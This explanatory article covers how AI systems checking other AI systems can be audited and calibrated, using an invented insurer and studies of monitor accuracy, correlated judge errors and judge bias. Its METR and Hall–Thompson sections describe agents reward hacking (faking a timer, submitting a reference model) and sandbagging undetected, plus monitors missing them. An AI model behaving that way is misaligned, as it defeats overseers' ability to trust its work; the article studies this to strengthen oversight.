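# Audit trails and structured human calibration when AI systems check other AI systems

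## What is multi-layer AI oversight, and what are records and human calibration for?

In multi-layer AI oversight, one AI system does a piece of work, a second checks it, and people supervise both. The first system, called the worker, might draft letters or write code. The second, called the checker, reviews the worker's output or actions and either passes or flags them. Some organisations add a second-level checker, which reviews the first checker's verdicts or rechecks the work it passed. Each stage of checking, automated or human, is a layer with its own inputs, criteria and verdicts.

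Audit trails and human calibration help people stay in charge of multi-layer AI oversight. An audit trail records what each layer did, and human calibration measures how often the automated checkers are wrong.

### Why organisations let AI check AI

The main reason to have AI systems check other AI systems is the volume of output. In a human-in-the-loop process, a person reviews each output before it takes effect. Alicia Mullery, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, said at its October 2025 conference for IT executives that the "human-in-the-loop equation is collapsing off itself", CIO Dive reported. Gartner's *Building Your AI Accuracy Survival Kit* (2026) gives an error rate of 3% to 25% for generative AI, without specifying a task.

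Software development offers firmer evidence, because every proposed code change (a "pull request") has a record of who reviewed it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues warn that such short-term signals miss defects and incidents. The study also covers only one company,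 which had no cap on its AI spending and is probably nearer the extreme than the average.

Public code shows a similar drift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviewing of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the open AI repositories of 224 organisations, found more mixed results. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get human review, but weighting by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate was below 30%.

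The interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising review volume pushes developers towards AI review, but the results don't show that AI review solves the volume problem. In the same study, 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid, and 14% had AI agents assigning review work to other agents.

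The other reason is speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than their supervisors can scrutinise them.

### A stack of layers at an invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer's AI drafts 100,000 claim decisions a month. If a careful reading takes five minutes, reading every draft would take about 8,300 hours a month, the work of more than fifty full-time people. The insurer therefore has a checker compare each draft with the claim file and the policy terms. Drafts that the checker flags go to human claims handlers before any letter is sent. Drafts that it passes go out without further review, unless the insurer pays for a second-level checker to re-read some of them. A manager above the handlers looks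 at monthly totals and can change the checker's instructions or switch it off. Each layer should have an accountable owner, a named person who has authority over it and answers for its results.

*LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of language models, names these human roles. The handlers do human-in-the-loop review, because each flagged output must pass through them, while the manager is "on the loop" and watches aggregate behaviour. The framework also distinguishes substantive review, in which a reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, a formal sign-off that reviewers drift towards when overloaded.

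Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, points out that if one AI audits another, someone has to audit the auditor, which raises the question of how many layers to add. Shark allows that a third level of AI might do this, but keeps human judgment as the final arbiter. An extra automated layer may catch more faults, though the gain is smaller if the models share blind spots, and it gives the insurer another system with an unknown error rate.

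### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "oversight" from "control", terms that policy documents often use interchangeably. Control is operational and acts before or during an event to prevent a failure. Oversight is either a matter of governance or happens after the event, and it works by detecting failures, correcting them or changing incentives. For example, a software check that blocks any of the insurer's payments above a set sum without a signature is control, while a quarterly review of letters already sent is oversight. The review may reveal a pattern of wrong refusals, but it prevents the next one only if somebody then changes or stops the process. Manheim and Homewood therefore hold that preventative oversight always needs control as well.

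The distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundaries. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which can count either as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system with a person in the loop. The insurer's checker can be interpreted in the same two ways. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but want it written down, along with the risks each method addresses and the ways it can fail.

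Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "oversight" more broadly, for any deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of an AI system by monitoring it and intervening. They divide it into three kinds, with examples from radiology:

- Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. The insurer's handlers do this.
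- Systemic oversight looks across many cases in order to retrain or redesign the system. A designer who watches for declining accuracy does this, and so does the insurer's manager.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining.

Manheim and Homewood call much of this real-time oversight "control". The phrase "multi-layer oversight" uses the broad sense of the word, but their question of whether a check can stop a bad output or only find one later is still useful for every layer. Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as something people do with support from technology. By that definition, the insurer's checker is a tool for overseers and cannot be an overseer itself.

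### What the checker catches and what it misses

Suppose 4% of the insurer's drafts are faulty, for example because the worker misread an exclusion or got the sum wrong. This true share of faulty outputs is the fault rate. The checker flags 80% of the faulty drafts, and that share is its sensitivity. It passes 97% of the sound drafts, which is its specificity, and flags the other 3%.

| | Faulty drafts | Sound drafts | All drafts |
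|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checker flags | 3,200 | 2,880 | 6,080 |
| Checker passes | 800 | 93,120 | 93,920 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,080 flags, 3,200 are right, or about 53%. This figure is easily confused with the 80% of faulty drafts that the checker flags. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a screening test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the disease test positive, but this does not mean that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has cancer. The share of right flags also depends on how common faults are. If the worker improved until only 1% of its drafts were faulty, the same checker would raise 3,770 flags, and only about 21% of them would be right. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity and specificity are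 generally considered stable for a given test, while the meaning of a positive or negative result depends on how common the condition is.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The insurer's checker judges 96.3% of all drafts correctly, but a checker that passed every draft would be right on about 96% of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) contains the same warning about AI judges that accept most answers when most answers are correct.

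All of this assumes that every draft reaches the checker. Coverage is the share of the worker's activity that the organisation records and checks. If a tenth of the drafts bypassed the checker through an older route, and faults were as common in those drafts as in the rest, the share of faults flagged would fall from 80% to 72%. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure where nothing better exists. If handlers corrected nine in ten of the flagged faults, the insurer would fix about 65% of all faults.

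The insurer does not know most of the figures in this table. It knows the last column, and handlers who work through the flags will find that about half are right. The 800 faults that passed are scattered among 93,920 unread drafts, about one in every 117.

### The two safeguards

In *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, a November feature for the trade publication Reworked, Barry (2025) warned that companies lose oversight and accountability without "clear audit trails and deliberately structured human calibration". The feature is based on interviews with consultants, academics and a software executive. It includes no measurements of either safeguard, and Barry does not say what the calibration would involve. In the feature, Shriram Natarajan of the advisory firm ISG asked for auditable records of AI-to-AI interactions that show what was checked, by which model and under which criteria.

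Barry also described Gartner's proposal for "two-factor error checking", in which an employee oversees one AI model while it reviews the work of another. Other accounts leave out the employee. CIO Dive called it a two-model fact-checking system, and iStart's *AI isn’t ready* mentions only one model checking another. Even Barry's version leaves open whether "oversees" means reading cases or glancing at a dashboard. Gartner also advises teams to agree in advance on a "good enough" level of accuracy and to use formal metrics for comparing outputs with a norm. Both require someone to measure errors, but according to iStart, 84% of chief information officers and IT leaders have no formal process for tracking AI accuracy.

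NIST, the US standards agency, defines an audit trail in its glossary as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events from the start of a transaction to its result. When AI systems check other AI systems, the trail must also be protected against unnoticed changes and let a third party establish what each system and person did, checked and approved. A transcript is only the raw record of one AI run, with its inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs. An insurer could keep every transcript and still be unable to link a draft to the verdict on it and the handler who released it. Reid and colleagues list this among their risk factors: when a task passes through several agents, the information is split between them and no single record contains all of it.

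Human calibration means comparing a checker's verdicts with human judgments on chosen cases, to measure its errors and correct its figures or settings. The calibration set is the cases that both people and the checker judge. This use of the word is close to its meaning in measurement science. CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?* quotes the international definition, which has two steps: compare an instrument's readings with a standard, then use the comparison to turn later readings into results. At the insurer, the human judgments are the standard and the checker's flag rate is the reading. That rate, 6.08%, overstates the true fault rate by half. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that raw rates like this are generally biased, and corrects them using sensitivity and specificity estimated from a calibration set. (Its positive case is a correct answer rather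 than a fault, so the two terms swap meanings.) Running the checker on more drafts cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from a small set of human judgments, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out.

Changing the checker is separate from calibrating it. Metrologists call such a change adjustment, and an instrument usually needs recalibration afterwards (JCGM, *adjustment of a measuring system*). If the manager rewrites the checker's instructions, last month's error rates no longer apply.

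"Calibration" has two other common uses. In machine learning, a model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. Someone still has to check those figures against the truth. In quality departments, the word refers to people. *Calibrations*, a help page from the software vendor Medallia, describes a calibration session as a meeting where reviewers align their scoring. This helps make human judgments usable as a standard, but it doesn't measure anything about the checker.

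Human calibration is planned, unlike the everyday habit of double-checking what an AI reviewer has flagged. A developer who reads only the AI's comments finds its false alarms but not the faults it missed.

Suppose a customer disputes a refusal from March. A good audit trail shows which documents the worker used, which version of the checker passed the draft, under which criteria, and that no person read it. It does not show whether the checker was right to pass the draft, because the entries for the 800 faulty drafts look the same as those for the 93,120 sound ones. Calibration shows that the checker misses about one fault in five, but not whether this customer's letter was among the misses or who could have stopped it. Manheim and Homewood make the related point that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what went wrong. The insurer also needs the audit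 trail for calibration, because it has to sample from everything the checker passed and know which version of the checker the error rates describe.

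## How reliable is one AI system at checking another?

The 80% sensitivity of the insurer's checker is invented. To measure a real checker's sensitivity, researchers need cases whose right answers people have already established, and few such collections exist for AI agents. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released one called MALT (METR, 2025). It holds 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Human reviewers read 2,690 of them and labelled 1,014 as benign and the rest as containing behaviour that could distort an evaluation. METR tested its checkers only on these reviewed transcripts.

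### Reward hacking and sandbagging

METR's tests concern reward hacking and sandbagging. An agent that reward-hacks gets a good score by breaking the rules of the task. In one MALT run, a model had to speed up a script that trains another model. It skipped the training and submitted a link to the reference model instead. An agent that sandbags underperforms on purpose, for example by making the mistakes a weaker model would make.

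METR found 103 examples of reward hacking among existing runs, mostly by investigating odd scores and searching for keywords. It found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage, stall or refuse tasks without getting caught, and had another model delete any mention of the instruction from Claude's written reasoning.

The checkers were ordinary language models with a prompt. They read each transcript in chunks and scored it from 0 to 10, and METR then chose the score at which to flag a transcript. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. METR reported results at a 5% false-positive rate, meaning the checker flags one benign transcript in twenty. That was about as many false alarms as its staff could read during an evaluation. At this setting, the best checkers caught 87% of the reward hacking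 and 78% of the sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with two of METR's original checkers and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. (Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all.)

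Newer models nearly closed the gap on reward hacking but hardly improved on sandbagging. This may be because reward hacking leaves traces in the code an agent submits, while some sandbagging shows up only in the agent's written reasoning. When METR hid that reasoning, the checkers did clearly worse on sandbagging and about the same on reward hacking, though few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

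The 80% may also be too high, because METR asked for most of the sandbagging in MALT and much of it is obvious. METR expects that real sandbagging could look just like ordinary weakness, in which case no single transcript would reveal it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that models able to complete longer tasks are better both at checking and at evading checkers, so greater capability doesn't automatically give the checker an advantage.

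Some of the misses were obvious. In one run, an agent told to make a piece of code faster replaced the clock that the scoring script relied on, which cut the measured time a thousandfold. The agent described the trick in a code comment. The checker, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored this transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers, so anyone who read only the verdict and its reasons would have thought nothing was wrong. METR's staff also found, by other means, a few obvious cases of reward hacking that their checkers had failed to flag.

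### Counting misbehaviour and catching it

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested are not a practical way to catch nearly every case. As Hall and Thompson tried to catch more cases, they had to sift through more false alarms.

If 1% of 100,000 transcripts contain reward hacking, a checker with METR's figures of 87% detection and 5% false positives would flag 870 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and 4,950 of the 99,000 benign ones. Someone who has to stop every bad run would read 5,820 flagged transcripts, of which about 15% contain reward hacking, and still miss 130 bad ones. Lowering the threshold would reduce the number missed but produce many more false alarms.

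Someone who knows the false-alarm and miss rates can estimate how common reward hacking is without knowing which flags are right. They can subtract the expected false alarms from the total flags and scale up for the expected misses, which gives the original 1%.

This works less well when misbehaviour is rare, because most flags are then false alarms and a small error in the assumed false-positive rate matters a lot. If the checker flagged 6% of benign transcripts but its owner believed the figure was 5%, the same calculation would give a misbehaviour rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate. Hall and Thompson's optimism about prevalence therefore depends on measuring the false-positive rate accurately, using the kind of transcript the checker will actually see.

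### What a second checker adds

A second checker can catch faults that the first one missed, but it catches fewer if it shares the first one's blind spots. At the insurer, a second checker would re-read the 93,920 drafts that the first one passed, which contain 800 faults. If it also has a sensitivity of 80% and its errors are independent of the first checker's, it catches 640 of the 800, and the two checkers together catch 96% of all faults. If it shares the first checker's blind spots, it might catch only 20% of the 800, or 160, which would bring the combined rate to 84%, compared with 80% for the first checker alone.

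An ordinary test of the second checker would not tell the insurer which case it was in. Say the insurer runs it on all 4,000 faulty drafts:

| Faulty drafts that the second checker flags | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Of the 3,200 that the first checker flagged | 2,560 (80%) | 3,040 (95%) |
| Of the 800 that the first checker missed | 640 (80%) | 160 (20%) |
| Of all 4,000 | 3,200 (80%) | 3,200 (80%) |

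The overall sensitivity is 80% either way, but in the bad case the second checker does best on faults that the insurer has already found. The insurer therefore has to measure the second checker's sensitivity on the faults that the first checker missed.

One in every 117 passed drafts has such a fault, so finding 50 by reading at random means reading about 5,900 drafts, which would take roughly 490 hours at five minutes each.

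The second checker also raises false alarms. If it flags 3% of the 93,120 sound drafts it re-reads, the claims handlers get about 2,800 more letters to look at. In the bad case, only about one in 18 of its flags would point to a real fault.

### How alike the errors of different models are

Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with a third by chance, and 42% of the time on the larger one, compared with about 13% by chance.

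Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An organisation that buys its checker from another vendor therefore gets some protection, but probably not much.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI models judged the free-text answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model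 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike as capability rose. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it. The study shows a correlation, not its cause. The likely cause is that developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, though the evidence for this is still thin. All of the models date from early 2025 or before.

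*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest to the insurer's problem because it measures how much additional judges help. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges were wrong about a third of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the judges would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

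Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the number of effective votes, n, is about 2.2. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall from nine. The number of effective votes also stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks and with other prompts.

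The same correlation, φ, can be used to roughly estimate how many of the faults missed by the insurer's first checker a second would also miss. If two checkers each miss a share m of all faults, the second misses a share m + φ(1 − m) of the faults the first missed. For the insurer, m is 0.2. The middle rows of this table use the lowest, average and highest correlations between pairs of judges in Kohli's main test.

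| Relation between the two checkers | φ | Caught out of 800 | Faults left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated errors (the good case) | 0 | 640 | 160 |
| Least similar pair of judges | 0.16 | 537 | 263 |
| Average pair | 0.39 | 390 | 410 |
| Most similar pair | 0.60 | 254 | 546 |
| Shared blind spots (the bad case) | 0.75 | 160 | 640 |

These figures suggest that a typical second checker would catch about half of what the first one missed, rather than 20% or 80%. They are too rough to base a budget on, because judging sentence pairs is a different task from checking claim letters, and Kohli's correlations mix misses with other kinds of error.

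Models resemble each other more on some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations concern the size of forecasting errors rather than right and wrong verdicts, so they don't fit directly into the table, but they are a reason not to treat 0.60 as a ceiling.

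### Preference for outputs like its own

A checker may also be lenient towards work that resembles what it would have produced. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this by having twelve judges decide whether outputs met criteria that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas or a test that a piece of code must pass.

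On the coding problems, most judges were more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. The ratio was 20 to 1 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 also judged 97% of the tests correctly, so a judge can have a very high ratio and still make few errors overall. On the simpler instruction-following prompts, the effect was weaker and statistically significant for only two judges.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that most of what earlier studies measured was self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to be unsure about other answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half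 of the results lost statistical significance. However, Pombal and colleagues report that the effect they found remains after controlling for difficulty and judge quality. Self-preference is therefore probably real, but smaller than the early studies suggested.

A checker that runs on the same model as the worker might approve a wrong sum because the draft looks familiar, or because it can't do the sum either. The damage to the insurer is much the same either way.

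The remedy depends on the cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story constraints, which have no prose style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the models did not know who had chosen each set. When labels named an author, the models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to the others, whether or not the labels were true. Removing the worker's name from a draft is therefore an easy precaution, but it won't help one model check another's sum if neither can do it.

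### Reading the first checker's verdict

Even a checker with different blind spots can lose its independence if it sees what the first checker decided. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges assessed agents' work on five datasets, then reassessed it with one sentence added to the input, a false claim that a domain expert had already screened the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judges then reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

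In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges (67% for one and 75% for the other), the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Both judges also deferred more often in runs where they had investigated longer.

The insurer's second checker would probably face a milder form of this. It re-reads only drafts that passed, and a false report of success did less harm than a false report of failure on four of the five datasets. In a separate test with one of the judges, claims attributed to an earlier AI judge influenced it less than claims attributed to an expert, though still substantially. But even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

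Telling the judge to reach its own conclusion prevents some harmful reversals, but it also prevents some corrections. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts. It also cut the corrections prompted by the note from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts. Brown and colleagues estimate that about a third of such corrections came from better investigation, so the instruction loses some real information.

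The alternative is to hide the earlier verdict from the later judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that seeing a previous score compromises the later judgment, and describes how easily such a score can remain in the judge's input, for example as a tag on a revised draft. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI pipeline that screens cryptocurrency transactions, changes the pipeline's structure rather than the prompt, because earlier work found that telling models to ignore a number does not remove its effect. The insurer could have its second checker record a verdict before seeing the first one.

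The audited system's account can have a similar influence. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports an experiment with 150 borderline cases. An AI auditor gave a first verdict, and the audited system could then reply. In 12% of cases, the auditor dropped a justified objection although the reply contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4%. In the 25 cases without a reply, the auditor never wrongly approved anything. The experiment is small, but it fits with METR's complaint, quoted by Hall and Thompson, that one of its AI analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

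### Making errors less alike

The studies of correlated errors also offer some hope. Error correlations between pairs in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which correspond to 263 and 546 remaining faults in the table above. Choosing a second checker whose errors differ from the first's could therefore matter more than adding a third or a fourth. Finding such a checker requires labelled cases, since a different brand name is a poor guide. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating error rates for each combination of judge and judged model.

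Combining several model families reduces self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five judges from five families showed less of it and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Some bias remained, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the mix of families. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that even weaker judges can be worth keeping if the aim is a well-calibrated probability and the organisation has labelled cases for calibrating the panel. Kohli's more pessimistic result is compatible with this because it concerns how often a panel's majority verdict is right. In that study, cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

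Narrow criteria offer limited help. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, judges that answered yes-or-no questions about an output showed much less self-preference than judges that chose between two outputs, but they did no better than judges that gave a single overall score. Asking about one criterion at a time worked slightly worse than asking about all of them together.

Giving the second checker different evidence seems more promising, but researchers have measured it less directly. METR's checkers caught more sandbagging when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its outputs. Brown and colleagues found fewer harmful reversals on coding tasks whose tests the judge could run than on file-handling tasks, but they did not measure how verifiable each task was. Neither result shows how many of one checker's misses another would catch, which is the figure the insurer needs.

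At the insurer, the second check could recalculate the payment from the claim file and the policy terms without reading the draft letter. An ordinary program might do this for simple policies. It would be unlikely to make the same arithmetic mistakes as a language model, but it would catch only errors in the calculation and would miss a misread exclusion.

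## What should the record of an AI check contain?

To find out how many of the first checker's misses a second checker catches, the insurer needs to know what each checker received, what it decided and which version was running. It needs the same facts when a customer disputes a refusal. An audit trail can supply them if software writes an entry at the time of every check, with these fields:

| Field | Contents | Question for an investigator |
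|---|---|---|
| Item | Identifier and exact version of the output | Did the checker judge the text that went out? |
| Worker | Model, version and settings | What produced the output? |
| Checker | Model, version and settings | Which measured error rates apply to this verdict? |
| Instructions | Prompt, criteria and threshold in force | What was the checker looking for? |
| Evidence | Documents and data that the checker received | Could the checker have seen the fault? |
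| Result | Verdict, score and stated reason | What did the checker conclude, and why? |
| Time | Start and end of the check | Did the check finish before the letter went out? |
| Action | What happened next | Did the verdict change anything? |
| Links | Entries for the layers below and above | Who or what else judged this item? |

The record should identify the exact version of the item that was checked. If someone edits a letter after the check, the verdict applies to a version that nobody sent. With each version, the insurer can store a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash.

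The record should also distinguish the model requested from the model that answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a set of common formats for monitoring software, has a separate field for each. A request for "gpt-4", for example, might reach the version "gpt-4-0613". A vendor could therefore replace the insurer's checker without the insurer changing anything, and only the second field would show the replacement.

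Even the same version of an AI checker may give a different verdict when an investigator reruns a check months later, so the record has to include the original verdict. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) point out in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* that the randomness in language models' outputs makes them hard to repeat, which hinders tracing and auditing. The record also has to include the threshold, because a score of 6 out of 10 could be a pass or a flag.

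The evidence field matters most when a checker misses something. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examines an agent's suspicious actions before they run. The auditor receives the task, the rules the action triggered and the agent's most recent records. The system keeps everything the agent wrote but shortens ordinary tool output, such as web pages and command logs, to save space. This is reasonable, but the auditor cannot detect a warning sign in text the system cut. If the auditor missed an attack for that reason, an investigator who saw only the task and the verdict would probably blame its judgment.

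A stated reason is useful but can be wrong, as it was when METR's checker missed the replaced clock. *LEDGER* (2026) arranges an agent's records so that a human reviewer can trace a reported result to the actions, files and checks behind it without relying on the agent's explanation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that information can influence a decision without supporting it. A list of everything the checker read therefore doesn't show that any of it justified the verdict.

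A check can also fail to finish. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an audit trail pattern in which software writes one entry before an action, one after it, and one if it fails. A starting entry with no later entry then shows that a check was interrupted. The result field needs a value for unfinished checks, since software that treats a timeout as a pass would otherwise record passes that no checker gave.

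### The human reviewer's entry

According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, most US health insurers can show that a person looked at a past decision when someone challenges it, but far fewer can show the data, rules and AI recommendation that existed at the time. Knight gives no figures, and the article comes from a vendor, CureIS Healthcare. Still, a name and a timestamp can't show whether someone reviewed a decision carefully or approved it as part of a batch.

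The insurer's entry for a human decision should list the documents the handler opened, not just those available. It should also state whether the handler could see the AI's verdict before deciding, because a handler who agrees with a visible verdict may simply be following it. If the handler decides first and then sees the verdict, the entry should include both the first decision and the final one. Hiding the verdict achieves little if handlers receive only flagged drafts, so the entry should also show how the case reached them.

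Time spent is a crude measure because a handler may leave a file open over lunch, but it can still reveal rushed reviews, such as forty refusals in one minute. The remaining fields are the decision, the reason and any override, where the handler decided against the AI's verdict.

US state insurance regulators have started to ask about overrides. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, has drafted questions for examiners of insurers that use AI. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners would consider whether reviewers have the qualifications and real authority to reverse or escalate a decision, and whether they do so and document it. The draft suggests override and escalation rates as measures of whether human review works. An insurer can calculate an override rate only if it records both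 the AI's verdict and the human decision for each case. The rate is also ambiguous by itself, because a handler may never override the checker either because it is excellent or because the handler isn't reading the files.

### Approvals and the Ojewale framework

The trail also needs entries for decisions about the system, recording who approved a threshold, a change of model or an exception to a rule, and why. The entry for a check shows which threshold was in force, but not who chose it. If the insurer's manager raises the threshold because the handlers have too many flags to read, the checker misses more faults, and a reader of the individual entries cannot tell why.

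Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, make such decisions central to their framework. They call them "first class objects", meaning that each decision gets a structured entry in the same time-ordered record as the technical events, instead of remaining in an email thread. The framework has three types of decision entry:

- An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset, the deployment of a model version or a wider rollout.
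- A risk waiver permits a departure from standard controls, within limits of time or scope.
- An attestation is a statement about licensing, the scope of data, the completeness of an evaluation or compliance with a policy.

Each entry names the decision's owner, the rationale, the systems it applies to, any constraints and the supporting documents.

The technical entries cover each stage of a model's development and use, in order. They start with the sources of the training data if the company trains its own model, or with the choice of model if the company, like the insurer, uses an existing one. Later entries cover fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), evaluation results, deployment and changes to prompts or settings. Once the system is running, the trail also records usage, signs of drift, incidents and repairs.

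The architecture has three parts, called capture, store and use. For capture, small pieces of software send an entry after events such as the end of a training run or a change to a live system's settings, and staff enter their own decisions through a separate tool. The store is an append-only log, which accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. Auditors use the log to build a timeline for one model or deployment, compare two versions or export evidence. All entries share a few core fields, and an industry can add its own requirements, such as approval before any deployment for high-risk uses.

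Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the framework with two invented cases. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. The audit trail records which model version was live that day, which prompt template and settings it used, which customers had access and who approved the rollout. The bank still has to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice.

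In the other case, an assistant drafts notes and follow-up plans for clinicians, and the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. The trail shows when each unit adopted the assistant, whether clinicians had to review its drafts and when someone changed the templates. It does not replace a review of the patients' charts. The safety office would like to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits. The framework covers this in principle, since it calls for organisations to link outputs to the decisions they influence, but none of its listed event types records what a clinician did with a draft.

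The framework also has no event type for one AI's verdict on another's output. The closest event type records when a guardrail (an automatic filter) steps in, so the log contains no verdict when the filter finds nothing. The core fields include only one model identifier, but a check involves at least two models. An organisation could log the checker as a deployed system with its own prompts and settings, but no core field would link a verdict to the evidence for it. Each entry's free-form details field could hold all of this, though two organisations would probably fill it in differently.

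Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source library to show that their design fits common software tools. They leave the question of how auditors would work with such trails to future research.

### How OpenTelemetry records a check

Engineers already have a shared format, OpenTelemetry, for part of this record. It treats each call to a model as a span, a timed record of one operation that can sit inside the span of a larger one. The span has fields for the model, its settings and, optionally, its instructions, inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of available fields, also includes an agent's identifier and version, the name of its prompt, and the arguments and results of its tool calls. These fields cover most of what the insurer needs to know about the worker.

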